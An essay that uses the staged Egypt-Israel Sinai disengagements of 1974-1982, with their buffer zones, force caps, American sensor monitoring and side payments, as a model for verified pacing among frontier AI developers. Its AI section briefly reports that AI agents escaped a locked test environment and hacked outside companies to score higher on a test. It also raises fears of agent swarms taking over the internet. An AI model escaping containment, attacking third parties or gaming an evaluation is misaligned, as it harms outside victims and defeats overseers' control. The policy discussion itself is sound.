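# The Sinai withdrawal as a model for staged restraint in AI development

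## The problem of who pulls back first

The Sinai Peninsula is an Egyptian desert of about 60,000 square kilometres that borders Israel. Israel captured it in 1967 and returned it in stages between 1974 and 1982. Egypt made commitments in return, including limits on its army in the land it recovered and, in 1979, a peace treaty. Outside observers checked the limits on both armies. In a *sequenced reciprocal withdrawal* like this one, each side gives something up in steps, and each step depends on the other side having taken its own.

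In 2026 some of the companies building the most advanced AI began to say they would slow down if their competitors verifiably did the same. Like Egypt and Israel, none of them wants to go first. The method that moved the two countries' armies apart in Sinai may or may not suit AI. The comparison is the author's own, not that of the people and organisations quoted below.

### Sinai from 1967 to 1973

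The Sinai Peninsula is a triangle pointing south, with the Mediterranean along its northern side. The Suez Canal and, south of it, the Gulf of Suez form the western side. The border with Israel and, south of it, the Gulf of Aqaba form the eastern side. East of the canal, 30 or 40 kilometres of flat sand lead to a line of hills that tanks can get through at only a few places, chiefly the Gidi and Mitla passes. More open desert stretches from the hills to the border, which is about 200 kilometres from the canal. The oil fields are well away from the route between the canal and the border, around Abu Rudeis on the Gulf of Suez coast. At the southern tip, Sharm el-Sheikh overlooks the Strait of Tiran, through which ships from the Israeli port of Eilat reach the Red Sea.

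Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in May 1967. Israel attacked on 5 June, and within days its army reached the east bank of the Suez Canal. The canal became a front line and stayed shut for eight years, so Egypt lost the canal tolls as well as Sinai's oil.

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on a strip of the east bank roughly ten kilometres deep. Some ten days later Israeli units pushed between two Egyptian armies, crossed to the west bank and turned south. When the fighting stopped in the last week of October, each side had troops on the other's side of the canal. The Egyptian Second Army held the east bank in the north and the Third Army held it further south, but Israeli forces behind the Third Army controlled the road that brought its food and water. Those Israeli forces were about 100 kilometres from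 Cairo, and their own supplies came through a corridor between the two Egyptian armies.

Both governments had good reason to pull back. Egypt could lose an army. Israel had called up its reservists, who normally drove its buses and ran its factories, and its economy could not spare them for long. But whichever side moved first would give up the position that made the other willing to bargain.

### Why neither side goes first

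Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose once whether to pull back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each box.

| | B pulls back | B stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A stays put** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pulls back, A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by staying. If B stays, A gets 0 by pulling back and 1 by staying. A therefore does one point better by staying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both stay and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pulling back. Talking beforehand does not help much, because B can promise to pull back and still gain a point by staying.

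Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess, though both would do better if they stayed silent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies in 2026, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

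The pullback can be divided into ten equal steps. When both sides take a step, each gains 0.2, a tenth of the increase from 1 to 3. When only A takes a step, A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.3. A always goes first, and takes its next step only after seeing that B has matched the last one.

The risk of going first has shrunk from 1 point to 0.1. B's temptation to cheat has shrunk too, and B now loses something by giving in to it. If B takes A's first slice and gives nothing back, A stops and B ends with 1.3, compared with 3 if B matches every slice. If B cheats at any later step except the last, it gains an extra 0.1 at once but loses 0.2 for every slice still to come.

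Nothing follows the tenth step, so B can cheat there and finish with 3.1. A can foresee this and keep its own tenth slice, which makes the ninth step the last. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth step, the eighth and so on back to the first. In theory, the whole exchange collapses if both sides are perfectly rational and know how many steps there are. The solution is to provide a benefit that continues after the final slice, such as trade or a yearly grant, but would end if B cheated. It must be worth more than 0.1 to B, but it need not come from A. An outside power can make a concession bearable with a *side payment* of money, arms, oil or guarantees.

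The stages of a real withdrawal also differ in value. The passes mattered more to Israel than the forty kilometres of sand in front of them, and no government would accept the same concession in return for each.

### Cheating, and the time it takes to notice

All of this assumes that A sees at once whether B has matched its slice. *Detection delay* is the time between one side starting to cheat and the other discovering it. In the ten-slice exchange, suppose that A completes three slices before it learns that B has matched none of them. B now gains by cheating from the seventh step onward, rather than only at the tenth, and the reward that keeps B honest to the end has to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.1. Poor monitoring therefore requires larger side payments. If A learns nothing until all ten slices are gone, B finishes with 4 and A with 0, the same result as if A had pulled back all at once.

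A *breakout* is a party's secret or sudden dash to regain or exceed what it has given up. The other side's options depend on its *response window*, the time it has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Suppose an army has agreed to keep its tanks behind a line but drives them across it in one night. If the tanks need three days to reach the passes and the defender learns of them after one, the window is two days. Israel had far less in October 1973, when its government ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of the attack, with most of its soldiers still at home.

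Neither side will take the other's word, so they use a *third-party monitor*, an outside body that both accept to observe and report whether each keeps its promises. Similarly, the buyer and seller of a pub often agree on an independent stocktaker to count the bottles.

Monitoring is hardest with *dual-use technology*, which has both permitted and forbidden uses, because possessing it does not reveal intent. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in both fertilizer and bombs, so an inspector who finds a barn full of it learns very little about what the farmer plans to do with it.

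### The same problem among AI developers

A *frontier developer* is a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta compete at or near this level. They depend on *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run the models.

The case for restraint rests largely on the fact that AI now does much of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it was adding to its codebase. The length of task that the best models could reliably finish was doubling about every four months. Anthropic did not claim that Claude could design its successor unaided, but thought this could happen before most institutions were ready. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test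 environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

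By then, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In their statement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they described the first-mover problem, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted the tools in place before anyone had to decide whether to use them. In September, a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify.

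The payoff table above may not be the right one for AI. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, one of the signatories whom thezvi quotes, fears that an international race would probably have no winner and that everyone would lose. If he is right, the table's 4 for racing on while the other side holds back is too high. That payoff might be only 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Neither side would then want to cheat a partner it trusted, and each would keep racing only for fear that the other would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and a trustworthy monitor might be enough to solve it. Anthropic describes something closer to the prisoner's dilemma, with an enormous incentive to defect quietly, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Nobody knows which description is correct, and two rivals may well disagree about it, so it would be risky to rely on an agreement that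 works only in a stag hunt.

The table also treats the two sides as equals. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a freeze at present positions would be worth much less than 3 to Beijing. In his essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. China's response was hostile, as Stan (2026) reported two days later in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

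Anthropic's precedent for a verified slowdown is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles. The company concedes that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI will not allow that much time. It also considers cheating harder to detect in AI, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs are general-purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. Sinai is attractive partly because Egypt and Israel moved quickly, signing their first disengagement agreement less than three months after the shooting stopped, even though they did not trust each other.

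Amodei's plan also has steps, but no rival has to match one before the next begins, whereas the Sinai withdrawal relied mainly on such matching. The first step puts *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, into each company, and Anthropic committed itself to this alone. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in order.

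### Pullback, pacing and full pause

"Slowing down" can mean several things, and they differ in how easily two rivals could trade them.

A *capability pullback* is a developer's decision to stop training for, releasing or using a particular AI capability. For example, a company might stop training its models to break into computer systems but keep improving their knowledge of medicine. The idea descends from *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper that proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability pauses certain activities and other developers follow. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

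*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a full pause in the development of more capable models "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His company, Anthropic, had sounded more open to a pause in June, when it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary one and expected to join if other developers near the frontier verifiably did. The two positions are compatible, since one can want an option without wanting to use it now. But a rival government deciding how much to rely on Anthropic's promise might still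 ask which position the company would act on.

Of these measures, a pullback is the most like returning part of the Sinai, because a developer gives up something specific and can do so one capability at a time. But most capabilities lack the clear boundaries that land has. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. If a model can pick up such a skill without specific training, a promise not to train for it may achieve little. The developer has firmer control over whether it releases or uses the model. But a company that stops using a model and keeps the files can restart it the same day, which leaves rivals almost no time to respond.

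## The disengagements of 1974 and 1975 and the American watch stations

An army can also undo a withdrawal quickly. In March 1975 Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, objected that leaving the Gidi and Mitla passes would cut Israel's warning of an Egyptian attack from twelve hours to six. Israel left them within a year anyway. By then the two countries had found ways to recover some of the lost warning time: empty ground between the armies, small garrisons on either side of it, and a camp of American civilians listening for tanks.

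### January 1974: the armies separate

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, negotiated the first agreement during a week of flights between Egypt and Israel. He told Egyptian officials that he had himself rejected an Israeli plan because it would have interrupted Egypt's hold on the canal bank, according to the State Department's record of the meeting (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

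The Egyptian and Israeli chiefs of staff signed a disengagement agreement on 18 January 1974, beside the road from Cairo to Suez. Under the agreement, reproduced in Waldheim's *Letter Dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General Addressed to the President* (1974), Israel withdrew entirely from the west bank of the canal. On the east bank, Egypt held the strip along the water, UN troops held the next, and Israel held the third, which reached the foot of the hills. Each strip was 6 to 10 kilometres wide, according to Vannoni's *Sensors in the Sinai* (1998), a study for the US Sandia National Laboratories. The Egyptian and Israeli strips were *limited-force zones*, areas where an agreement caps the troops and weapons a side may keep.

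After the 1974 disengagement, Israel still held the passes and more than 90 per cent of Sinai. But the Israel State Archives' *The Agreement on Separation of Forces with Egypt* (2014) notes that this was Israel's first withdrawal from land it had occupied in 1967.

Officers from both armies had five days to work out the details, and the troop movements had to begin within a week of the signing and finish within 40 days. They ran from 25 January to 4 March. At each stage Israeli troops handed an area to the UN force, which held it for a few hours and then let the Egyptians in. The two armies never had to meet, and Israel could have stopped if any handover had gone wrong.

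According to JTA's *Nixon Letter on Arms Reduction Signed*, President Nixon set out the caps in identical letters, which Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir and Egyptian President Anwar Sadat each signed. The published agreement does not include the caps. Each leader thus promised Washington to limit the army without having to sign that limit in a public document with the enemy.

Egypt had to cut its forces on the canal's east bank from five infantry divisions to 7,000 men and 30 tanks, but it did not have to scrap anything. In another memorandum from the Office of the Historian, Israel's head of military intelligence counted about 1,100 Egyptian tanks west of the canal. The cap gave Israel more time to respond, because those tanks would have to cross the water in view of the other side before they could attack. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a promise not to deploy a model, rather than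 a promise not to build one.

Egypt also told the United States that it intended to clear the canal and rebuild the towns along it. The U.S. government passed this on to Israel in a memorandum, reprinted in the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* (2015). Israel had reason to welcome this, since a working canal and inhabited towns would give Egypt more to lose in another war.

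### September 1975: the passes and the oil

The second round was harder. Egypt wanted the passes and the oil fields at Abu Rudeis and Ras Sudr, which supplied about half of Israel's oil. Israel wanted to keep its listening station at the western end of the Gidi Pass, and it wanted Egypt to renounce the state of war, which Sadat could not formally do without seeming to desert the other Arab countries. The talks broke down in March 1975.

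Sadat then unexpectedly announced that he would reopen the canal on 5 June. At the start of June he told President Gerald Ford that, although he still objected to the Israeli station, he might accept an American presence there. Israel, at Peres's urging, asked for American civilians to run early-warning posts in the buffer zone. Egypt agreed, provided that it got its own listening station facing the Israeli lines.

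Egypt and Israel initialled the agreement on 1 September and signed it in Geneva on 4 September, according to the Office of the Historian's *Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement*. Israel's line moved to just east of the passes. Egypt's limited-force zone reached about 30 kilometres from the canal, and the UN buffer quadrupled in area. The oil coast in the south became a separate area where only the UN could have soldiers. Egypt could send in oil workers and 700 police, of whom 500 could carry arms.

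The table gives the limits on each side's zone. The 1974 figures are Vannoni's, and those for 1975 come from the annex he reprints.

| In each limited-force zone | January 1974 | September 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Tanks | 30 | 75 |
| Artillery pieces | 72, medium range | 72, range up to 12 km |
| Infantry battalions | – | 8 |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | – | none, nor within 10 km behind the zone |

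Press reports at the time gave different numbers. In January 1974, JTA's *Israel, Egypt Agree on Disengagement* carried an unconfirmed report that Egypt could keep only about 3,000 men east of the canal. In 1975, JTA's *Army Engaged in Moving Operation as Consequence of New Sinai Accord* gave the artillery limit as 60.

The 1975 caps were closer to what Israel had asked for than to what Egypt wanted. According to a negotiating paper in the Ford Library, Israel proposed 7,000 men, 75 tanks and 36 guns, while Egypt's General Gamasy wanted 21,000 men, 150 tanks, 120 guns and 15 battalions of anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt did better on guns. An American draft, also in the Ford Library, still set the limit at 36, but the final cap was 72. Both sides also promised not to place weapons where they could reach the other's line.

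A protocol signed on 22 September 1975 set the handover times to the hour. The handovers began on the oil coast, with Ras Sudr in the middle of November and the rest of the coast's oil area on 1 December. The northern sectors followed between 12 January and 22 February 1976. In the last one, UN troops entered an Israeli-held area at nine in the morning on 18 February and the Israelis left it at noon on the 21st. At noon the next day the UN handed Egypt another area in the same sector. The American monitors had their equipment fully working on the evening of 19 February, so they were watching the passes before Israel had to leave its last positions.

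In return, Egypt promised not to use or threaten force or impose a blockade, and it let non-military Israeli cargoes through the canal. It also accepted yearly renewals of the UN force, and Sadat agreed to ease the boycott of some companies that traded with Israel and to tone down anti-Israel propaganda. Egypt could have reversed most of this quickly, whereas Israel would have had to fight to retake the passes. Israel would probably not have withdrawn in exchange for Egypt's promises alone.

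### What Washington paid

The United States made up much of the difference. In secret letters and memoranda, which the Center for Israel Education summarises, it gave Israel assurances about future weapons, money and oil, and about Israel's prospects of keeping the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria. It also promised not to recognise or negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization until that organization recognised Israel. This had little to do with the Sinai, and some of the burden fell on Palestinians, who were not represented at the talks.

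The United States offered Israel a side payment that closely matched its concession on oil. Israel was giving up wells, so the American government undertook to ask Congress for money to enlarge Israel's oil reserve from about six months' supply to a year's, according to a text in the Ford Library. The expansion was to take no more than four years. The Shah of Iran had already offered in February to sell Israel oil if it gave up the fields. The American government also said in the same text that it would not expect Israel to start carrying out the agreement until Egypt let Israeli cargoes through the canal.

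The United States also helped Egypt. It spent $13 million building and equipping the Egyptian listening station and, according to the Center for Israel Education, promised general assistance to both countries. A White House memorandum in the Ford Library shows that by February 1976 Ford had approved the sale of six C-130 transport aircraft and military training for Egypt. The aircraft mattered less for their military value than as a sign that Egypt, which Moscow had armed until recently, had another patron.

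### Four sets of eyes

The UN Emergency Force, which had arrived after the 1973 ceasefire, did the routine work. Its size settled at about 4,000 soldiers, from countries such as Sweden, Ghana and Indonesia. They marked the lines with white oil drums, each visible from the one before, and controlled who entered the buffer zone. Every two weeks they inspected the limited-force zones, accompanied by an officer from the army under inspection. Either side could demand an extra inspection, which the UN had to carry out within 24 hours.

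Israel did not think this was enough. In May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had ordered an earlier UN force out of Sinai, and war had followed within weeks. In 1974 the United States therefore promised to vote against any withdrawal of the new force that Israel had not agreed to. But the force's mandate still needed regular renewal. JTA's *Israel Opposed to Any Changes in Resolutions Governing UNEF's Role* reported that when an extension was in doubt in July 1975, the Israeli cabinet refused to accept changes to the force's role in exchange for one and proposed a substantial American presence.

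The UN force also had practical weaknesses. Owen Roberts, deputy director of the American mission in the desert, described them in the *Sinai Reader*, a collection of interviews by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The force's outposts of five to ten men were mostly out of sight of one another and could see nothing at night. When an aircraft crossed the buffer, the Swedes might identify it as an Israeli-built jet, the Indonesians might disagree, and the Ghanaians might report a day later, after the ration truck had visited their outposts. The commander could take two or three days to form a view, while a jet could reach either capital in minutes.

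American reconnaissance planes covered the whole area. They flew about once every ten days to two weeks under the 1974 arrangement, and every seven to ten days from 1975. The results went to Egypt, Israel and the UN, any of which could ask for an earlier flight. Roberts remembered the aircraft as the SR-71, but two other diplomats, including Wayne White, who later helped to run the programme in Washington, named the U-2. White told ADST that the commander of the Egyptian station had papered his office walls with the photographs.

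The two armies also watched each other directly. Each could send up to two planes at a time along the middle of the buffer, no lower than 15,000 feet, during alternating 24-hour periods. Each had its own surveillance station inside the buffer, with up to 250 staff and nothing heavier than light machine guns. Staff at the Israeli station could see ships in the Suez Canal. An American official at the gate of each station checked what went in and out day and night, and inspectors visited about once a month. Roberts thought this design very sound, because no government would leave warning of an attack entirely to someone else.

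### The American camp

Americans operated the fourth part of the system. The Sinai Support Mission, a small office in Washington, ran the Sinai Field Mission in the desert. Congress, wary after Vietnam, barred serving soldiers and intelligence officers from operating the system, and the agreement capped the number of American civilians at 200. About 160 served there, living in prefabricated rooms made for a Holiday Inn that was never built. They were mostly employees of E-Systems, a Texas electronics company, together with some two dozen American officials.

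The United States could withdraw its staff only if it judged that they were in danger or no longer needed, or if Egypt and Israel jointly asked it to leave. Neither country could dismiss the monitors on its own, the way Nasser had dismissed UN peacekeepers in 1967.

The camp watched 620 square kilometres around the passes, a tiny part of Sinai but one that a tank army would have to use. It had three watch stations and four sensor fields, with 200 to 300 sensors in all. At first these were only seismic, and other types came later at selected spots.

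If a truck approaches one of the passes at night, a seismic sensor in the soil can detect it from up to 500 metres away. It can detect a person on foot from up to 50. The sensors lie in rows of three at right angles to the road. A light vehicle sets off only the nearest, and a heavier one also sets off those further out, which gives an idea of its weight. Where a microphone is attached, three seismic signals within 20 seconds switch it on for 15 seconds so that someone can listen for an engine. A magnetic sensor reacts to moving iron or steel. It can detect a medium truck at 15 to 20 metres and a man with a rifle at three or four, which helps to distinguish him from a camel. A cable under the road gives a signal proportional to the weight passing over it. On some tracks, the truck also breaks two parallel infrared beams, and the order shows its direction.

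The sensors' signals reach the nearest watch station by radio and appear as marks on a strip of paper. Two operators read the strip and then look for the truck. They can see a large vehicle from about 20 kilometres away by day and, with a night-vision scope, from about five at night. The sensor readings show where to look, but a person has to confirm the crossing. The western end of the Gidi Pass had no watch station, because the builders could not find the rocks marking the planned site of the base camp and put the camp out of sight of that entrance. Patrols had to check alarms there until a television camera arrived in 1977.

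If the truck had no permission to be there, the operators radioed the State Department officer on duty at the base camp. The officer signed a report and sent it by uncoded teletype to the Israeli government, the Egyptian defence ministry, the UN's chief coordinator in Jerusalem, the UN force's headquarters in Ismailia and the American missions in both countries. It went to all of them at the same time, so neither side saw it first, and could arrive within five minutes. Disputes went to a joint commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, under a UN chairman, which met monthly or within 24 hours of a request.

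The equipment was simple, partly left over from Vietnam, and not secret. General Ensio Siilasvuo, who commanded the UN force, called it old-fashioned. Vannoni considers that an advantage because both armies could understand the devices and had less reason to suspect the Americans of using them to spy.

### Two hundred alarms a day

The sensors went off about 200 times a day. Some 6,000 authorized vehicles a month set them off while driving through the sensor fields, as did gazelles, camels, fog and sonic booms. Rodents chewed the connectors for the salt left by technicians' hands, until the technicians began wearing gloves. Bedouin herders came and went freely and stole the batteries from the television camera.

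At that rate the operators must have handled well over a quarter of a million activations between February 1976 and January 1980. In the same period the Americans reported 90 violations, all minor, to the joint commission. They attributed 67 to Israel, two to Egypt, 19 to unidentified aircraft and two to unidentified people. The monitoring cost $92.7 million, or about $24 million a year.

The diplomats' figures are higher. Roberts remembered 71 Israeli violations by the time he left, and his colleague Russell Sveda mentioned 80 in a single report. Everyone agrees that Egypt committed two. Vannoni attributes the imbalance partly to geography, because the eastern sensor fields lay right beside the Israeli zone. The diplomats thought that the Israelis were also testing the system. According to Sveda, an Israeli general cheerfully admitted this and said that the Americans had missed a lot of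 violations.

He may have been right. White recalled that during a three-day storm in the winter of 1978–79 an Israeli patrol drove a mile or so into the buffer, and the monitors learned of it from the tyre tracks. Roberts told ADST about a more serious case. An American at the gate of the Israeli station, a former Marine, spotted a bazooka in the back of a food truck. The station's commander denied it and produced a mock-up. The Americans then closed the station on a Friday, when about 100 Israelis were waiting to go home for the Sabbath. They had no written authority to do so and did not ask Washington. By nightfall the commander had handed over the bazooka. Much later Roberts learned that the Israelis had hidden illegal weapons there before the Americans arrived. The inspectors had missed them despite having the right to see the whole station. The count of ninety therefore covers only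 the violations that the monitors caught and reported, and the total is unknown.

The system also helped to clear up false alarms. One night an Israeli major telephoned to report three Egyptian helicopters inside the buffer and threatened to shoot them down. The sensors had detected nothing, although a helicopter's downdraught would have set off many of them. Staff at an American outpost could see red lights far to the west. The Americans at the camp called the Israeli listening station, where staff had been watching the same lights over the canal, about 30 miles away, and agreed to tell Tel Aviv. In the early days, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian blasting had each made the other side fear that the war had resumed, and the Americans quickly cleared up both scares.

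The American field mission shut down its sensors on 25 January 1980, while Israel was withdrawing further east under the 1979 peace treaty. The mission stayed and took over the UN force's inspections at the request of Egypt and Israel, after the Soviet Union blocked a further extension of the force in July 1979. Light aircraft surveyed each area first, and then teams of two Americans and a liaison officer from the country under inspection counted men and weapons by hand. They cited 29 minor violations before a new multinational force replaced them in April 1982.

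### Did the watching lead to the treaty?

Vannoni says the confidence created by the monitoring was a major contributor to the 1979 treaty. He quotes Itshak Lederman, an Israeli officer whose doctoral research reached much the same conclusion. Part of this is hard to dispute, because Israel would not leave the passes without Americans there, and without them there would probably have been no second agreement for a treaty to build on. The request of July 1979 is also evidence, because both governments chose to give the field mission more to do after more than three years' experience of it.

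Roberts did not believe that his monitoring mission had ever earned the full trust of Egypt or Israel, let alone taught them to trust each other. The US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, visited in 1977 and concluded that the surveillance mattered less than the presence of Americans. The Defense Department had advised from the start that far fewer people could run the sensors by remote control. If the auditors were right, Egypt and Israel were reassured mainly because an attack through the passes would run into American citizens, and better sensors would not have added much.

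Much else changed between 1975 and 1979. Sadat had turned from Moscow to Washington, and without Soviet arms he could not easily have fought another war. The canal was earning money again. In November 1977 he flew to Jerusalem, though the monitoring arrangements did not require it, and in 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent 13 days mediating between him and the Israeli prime minister. Israel and Syria had also signed a disengagement agreement in 1974, with a UN buffer and limits on forces, but by 1979 they were no nearer to a treaty. *The History of Peacekeeping in the Sinai Desert, 1956-2002* (Kiser, 2003), written by a US Army major, concludes that peace is made by nations rather than peacekeepers.

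The monitoring probably played a narrower role, making the withdrawal from the passes acceptable to Israel and keeping small incidents from escalating, which gave politicians time to attempt a larger agreement. In May 1978, before the treaty talks had succeeded, Israel's president asked Siilasvuo whether Israel could trust the Egyptians. The general, who had watched both armies for more than four years, replied that he would not trust anybody. He advised Israel to build economic and other ties with Egypt that would make keeping the agreement in Egypt's own interest.

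## The 1979 peace treaty: what each side gave up and in what order

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty on 26 March 1979. Israel promised to withdraw all its soldiers and civilians from Sinai within three years. Egypt promised to recognise Israel, treat it as an ordinary neighbour and keep most of its army out of the land it got back. The treaty also provided for trade and oil sales.

Israel still held nearly all of the Sinai when the treaty talks began. By February 1976 it had left 6,180 square kilometres, about a tenth of the peninsula, according to JTA's *Israel Leaves an Area Where Its Bloodiest Wars Took Place*. It still had its air bases, Sharm el-Sheikh and a group of settlements near the Mediterranean, the largest of which was the town of Yamit. In 1977 it also found oil at Alma, on the Gulf of Suez.

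### Sadat in Jerusalem

In November 1977 Sadat flew to Jerusalem and spoke in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He gave up no land or weapons by going, and Israel had promised him nothing in return. The visit was persuasive because it wrecked his standing in the Arab world. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. A leader planning another war could easily have sent a friendly message, but he would have had little reason to do himself that much damage. Even so, Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned in a newspaper interview just before the visit that it might be a deception.

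Hamzawy, Yerkes and Selfe (2026), in *U.S. Peace Mediation in the Middle East*, call Sadat's visit to Jerusalem a bold political risk and point to Egypt's later removal from the Arab League and Sadat's assassination. Sadat had some contact with Israel before he went. The Cairo Review's *Half Right and Still Waiting* describes talks in Morocco two months earlier. A participant in the peace process recalls in the Middle East Institute's *Legacy of Camp David* that Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, had sounded each other out through trusted emissaries.

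A signal like Sadat's November 1977 speech in Jerusalem helps most in a stag hunt, where each side would willingly pull back if it trusted the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is still tempted to cheat after the speech. Egypt and Israel could not be sure which situation they were in, and they spent the next sixteen months negotiating who would do what and when.

### Ambassadors in exchange for a timetable

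In September 1978 Carter brought both leaders to Camp David, his country retreat in Maryland. He soon stopped their joint meetings. According to *Jimmy Carter and the United States in the 1979 Egypt-Israel Peace Treaty*, he took an American draft to each man separately and revised it until both accepted the same text.

Egypt and Israel signed two frameworks at Camp David. One set out the terms of a treaty, including Israel's complete withdrawal from Sinai. The other proposed self-government for the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza, which Israel had also occupied since 1967. Carter had tried to make the Egyptian agreement depend on progress for the Palestinians but, according to the Cairo Review, he decided before the summit ended that this would not work.

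The State Department's white paper *Egyptian-Israeli Peace Negotiations* (1978) describes a trade the negotiators made over the order of steps early in the autumn talks in Washington. Israel would set out a sector-by-sector timetable for speeding up its withdrawal to an interim line. In return, Egypt would exchange ambassadors a month after Israel reached that line, while Israel still held a large part of Sinai. Israel's cabinet then refused to detail the phases and Egypt took back its offer on ambassadors, but neither country lost anything because neither had yet carried out its part.

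Egypt next offered to send Israel an ambassador one month after a Palestinian self-governing authority took office, perhaps in Gaza first. In January 1979 its prime minister, Mostafa Khalil, argued for setting a date for that authority in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. Without a date, he wrote, the authority's start would depend on "the unilateral will of Israel" and the treaty would become a separate peace. Israel did not want its treaty with Egypt to depend on other negotiations, because if the Palestinians or Jordan refused to take part, it might leave Sinai and never receive an ambassador.

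Israel largely won this argument. The treaty required each party to keep its promises "without regard to action or inaction of any other party", and talks on Palestinian self-government became a goal rather than a condition. The talks produced no self-government during the withdrawal. The final terms also restored the original trade. The appendix to the treaty's military annex detailed the phases of withdrawal, and Sadat promised to exchange ambassadors one month after the interim withdrawal. As with the troop limits of 1974, he found it easier to make this promise to Washington than to Israel. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing shows that he put it in a letter to Carter, who passed it on to Begin.

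Dropping the Palestinian condition made the sequence workable, but it disadvantaged Palestinians, who were not represented at the talks. AI developers negotiating a pacing agreement would face a similar choice, since a rule that no company slows down until all of them join would let the most reluctant one block any slowdown.

### Five handovers in nine months

The deadlines ran from 25 April 1979, when the two governments exchanged ratifications. Israel had nine months to withdraw behind a line from just east of El Arish, on the Mediterranean, to Ras Muhammad, at the southern tip of Sinai. It had three years to withdraw behind the international border. The appendix divided the nine months into five sub-phases, ending after two, three, five, seven and nine months. UN troops were to enter each area before any Egyptians. A joint commission could adjust the plans but not the nine-month and three-year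 limits.

When the treaty was ratified, the state of war ended and Egypt gave Israeli ships the right to use the Suez Canal. Egypt did not have to establish normal relations, which included ending its economic boycott, until Israel had withdrawn to the interim line.

The table pairs the two sides' steps. The last column shows which side would have lost more if the other had stopped at that point, which is a judgement and not part of the treaty.

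| Date | Israel's step | Egypt's step | More exposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 1979 | Ratifies, which starts the three-year deadline | Ends the state of war and opens the canal to Israeli ships | Egypt |
| 25 May 1979 (due 25 June) | Returns El Arish | No new step | Egypt |
| July 1979 (due 25 July) | Returns desert east of the 1975 line | No new step | Egypt |
| Late September 1979 (due 25 September) | Returns about 7,000 square kilometres | No new step | Roughly even |
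| November 1979 | Returns Santa Katerina two months early, then the Alma oil field | Agrees to sell Israel two million tons of oil a year | Israel |
| 25 January 1980 | Reaches the interim line | Begins normal relations | Israel |
| February 1980 | Opens an embassy in Cairo | Exchanges ambassadors and repeals its boycott laws | Egypt |
| 25 April 1982 | Returns the last third, except Taba | Keeps its army out of the border strip and continues relations | Israel |

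Egypt was exposed at the start because it had already quarrelled with the other Arab states while Israel still held about nine-tenths of Sinai. The early handovers let Sadat show that the treaty was returning land. Israel returned El Arish, the capital of Sinai, a month before the deadline. It was the first inhabited Arab town captured in 1967 that Israel gave up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis lower flag, give back Sinai to Egypt*. Time's *A hero's welcome for Sadat as Egypt returns to El Arish* describes honour guards from both armies watching the change of flags.

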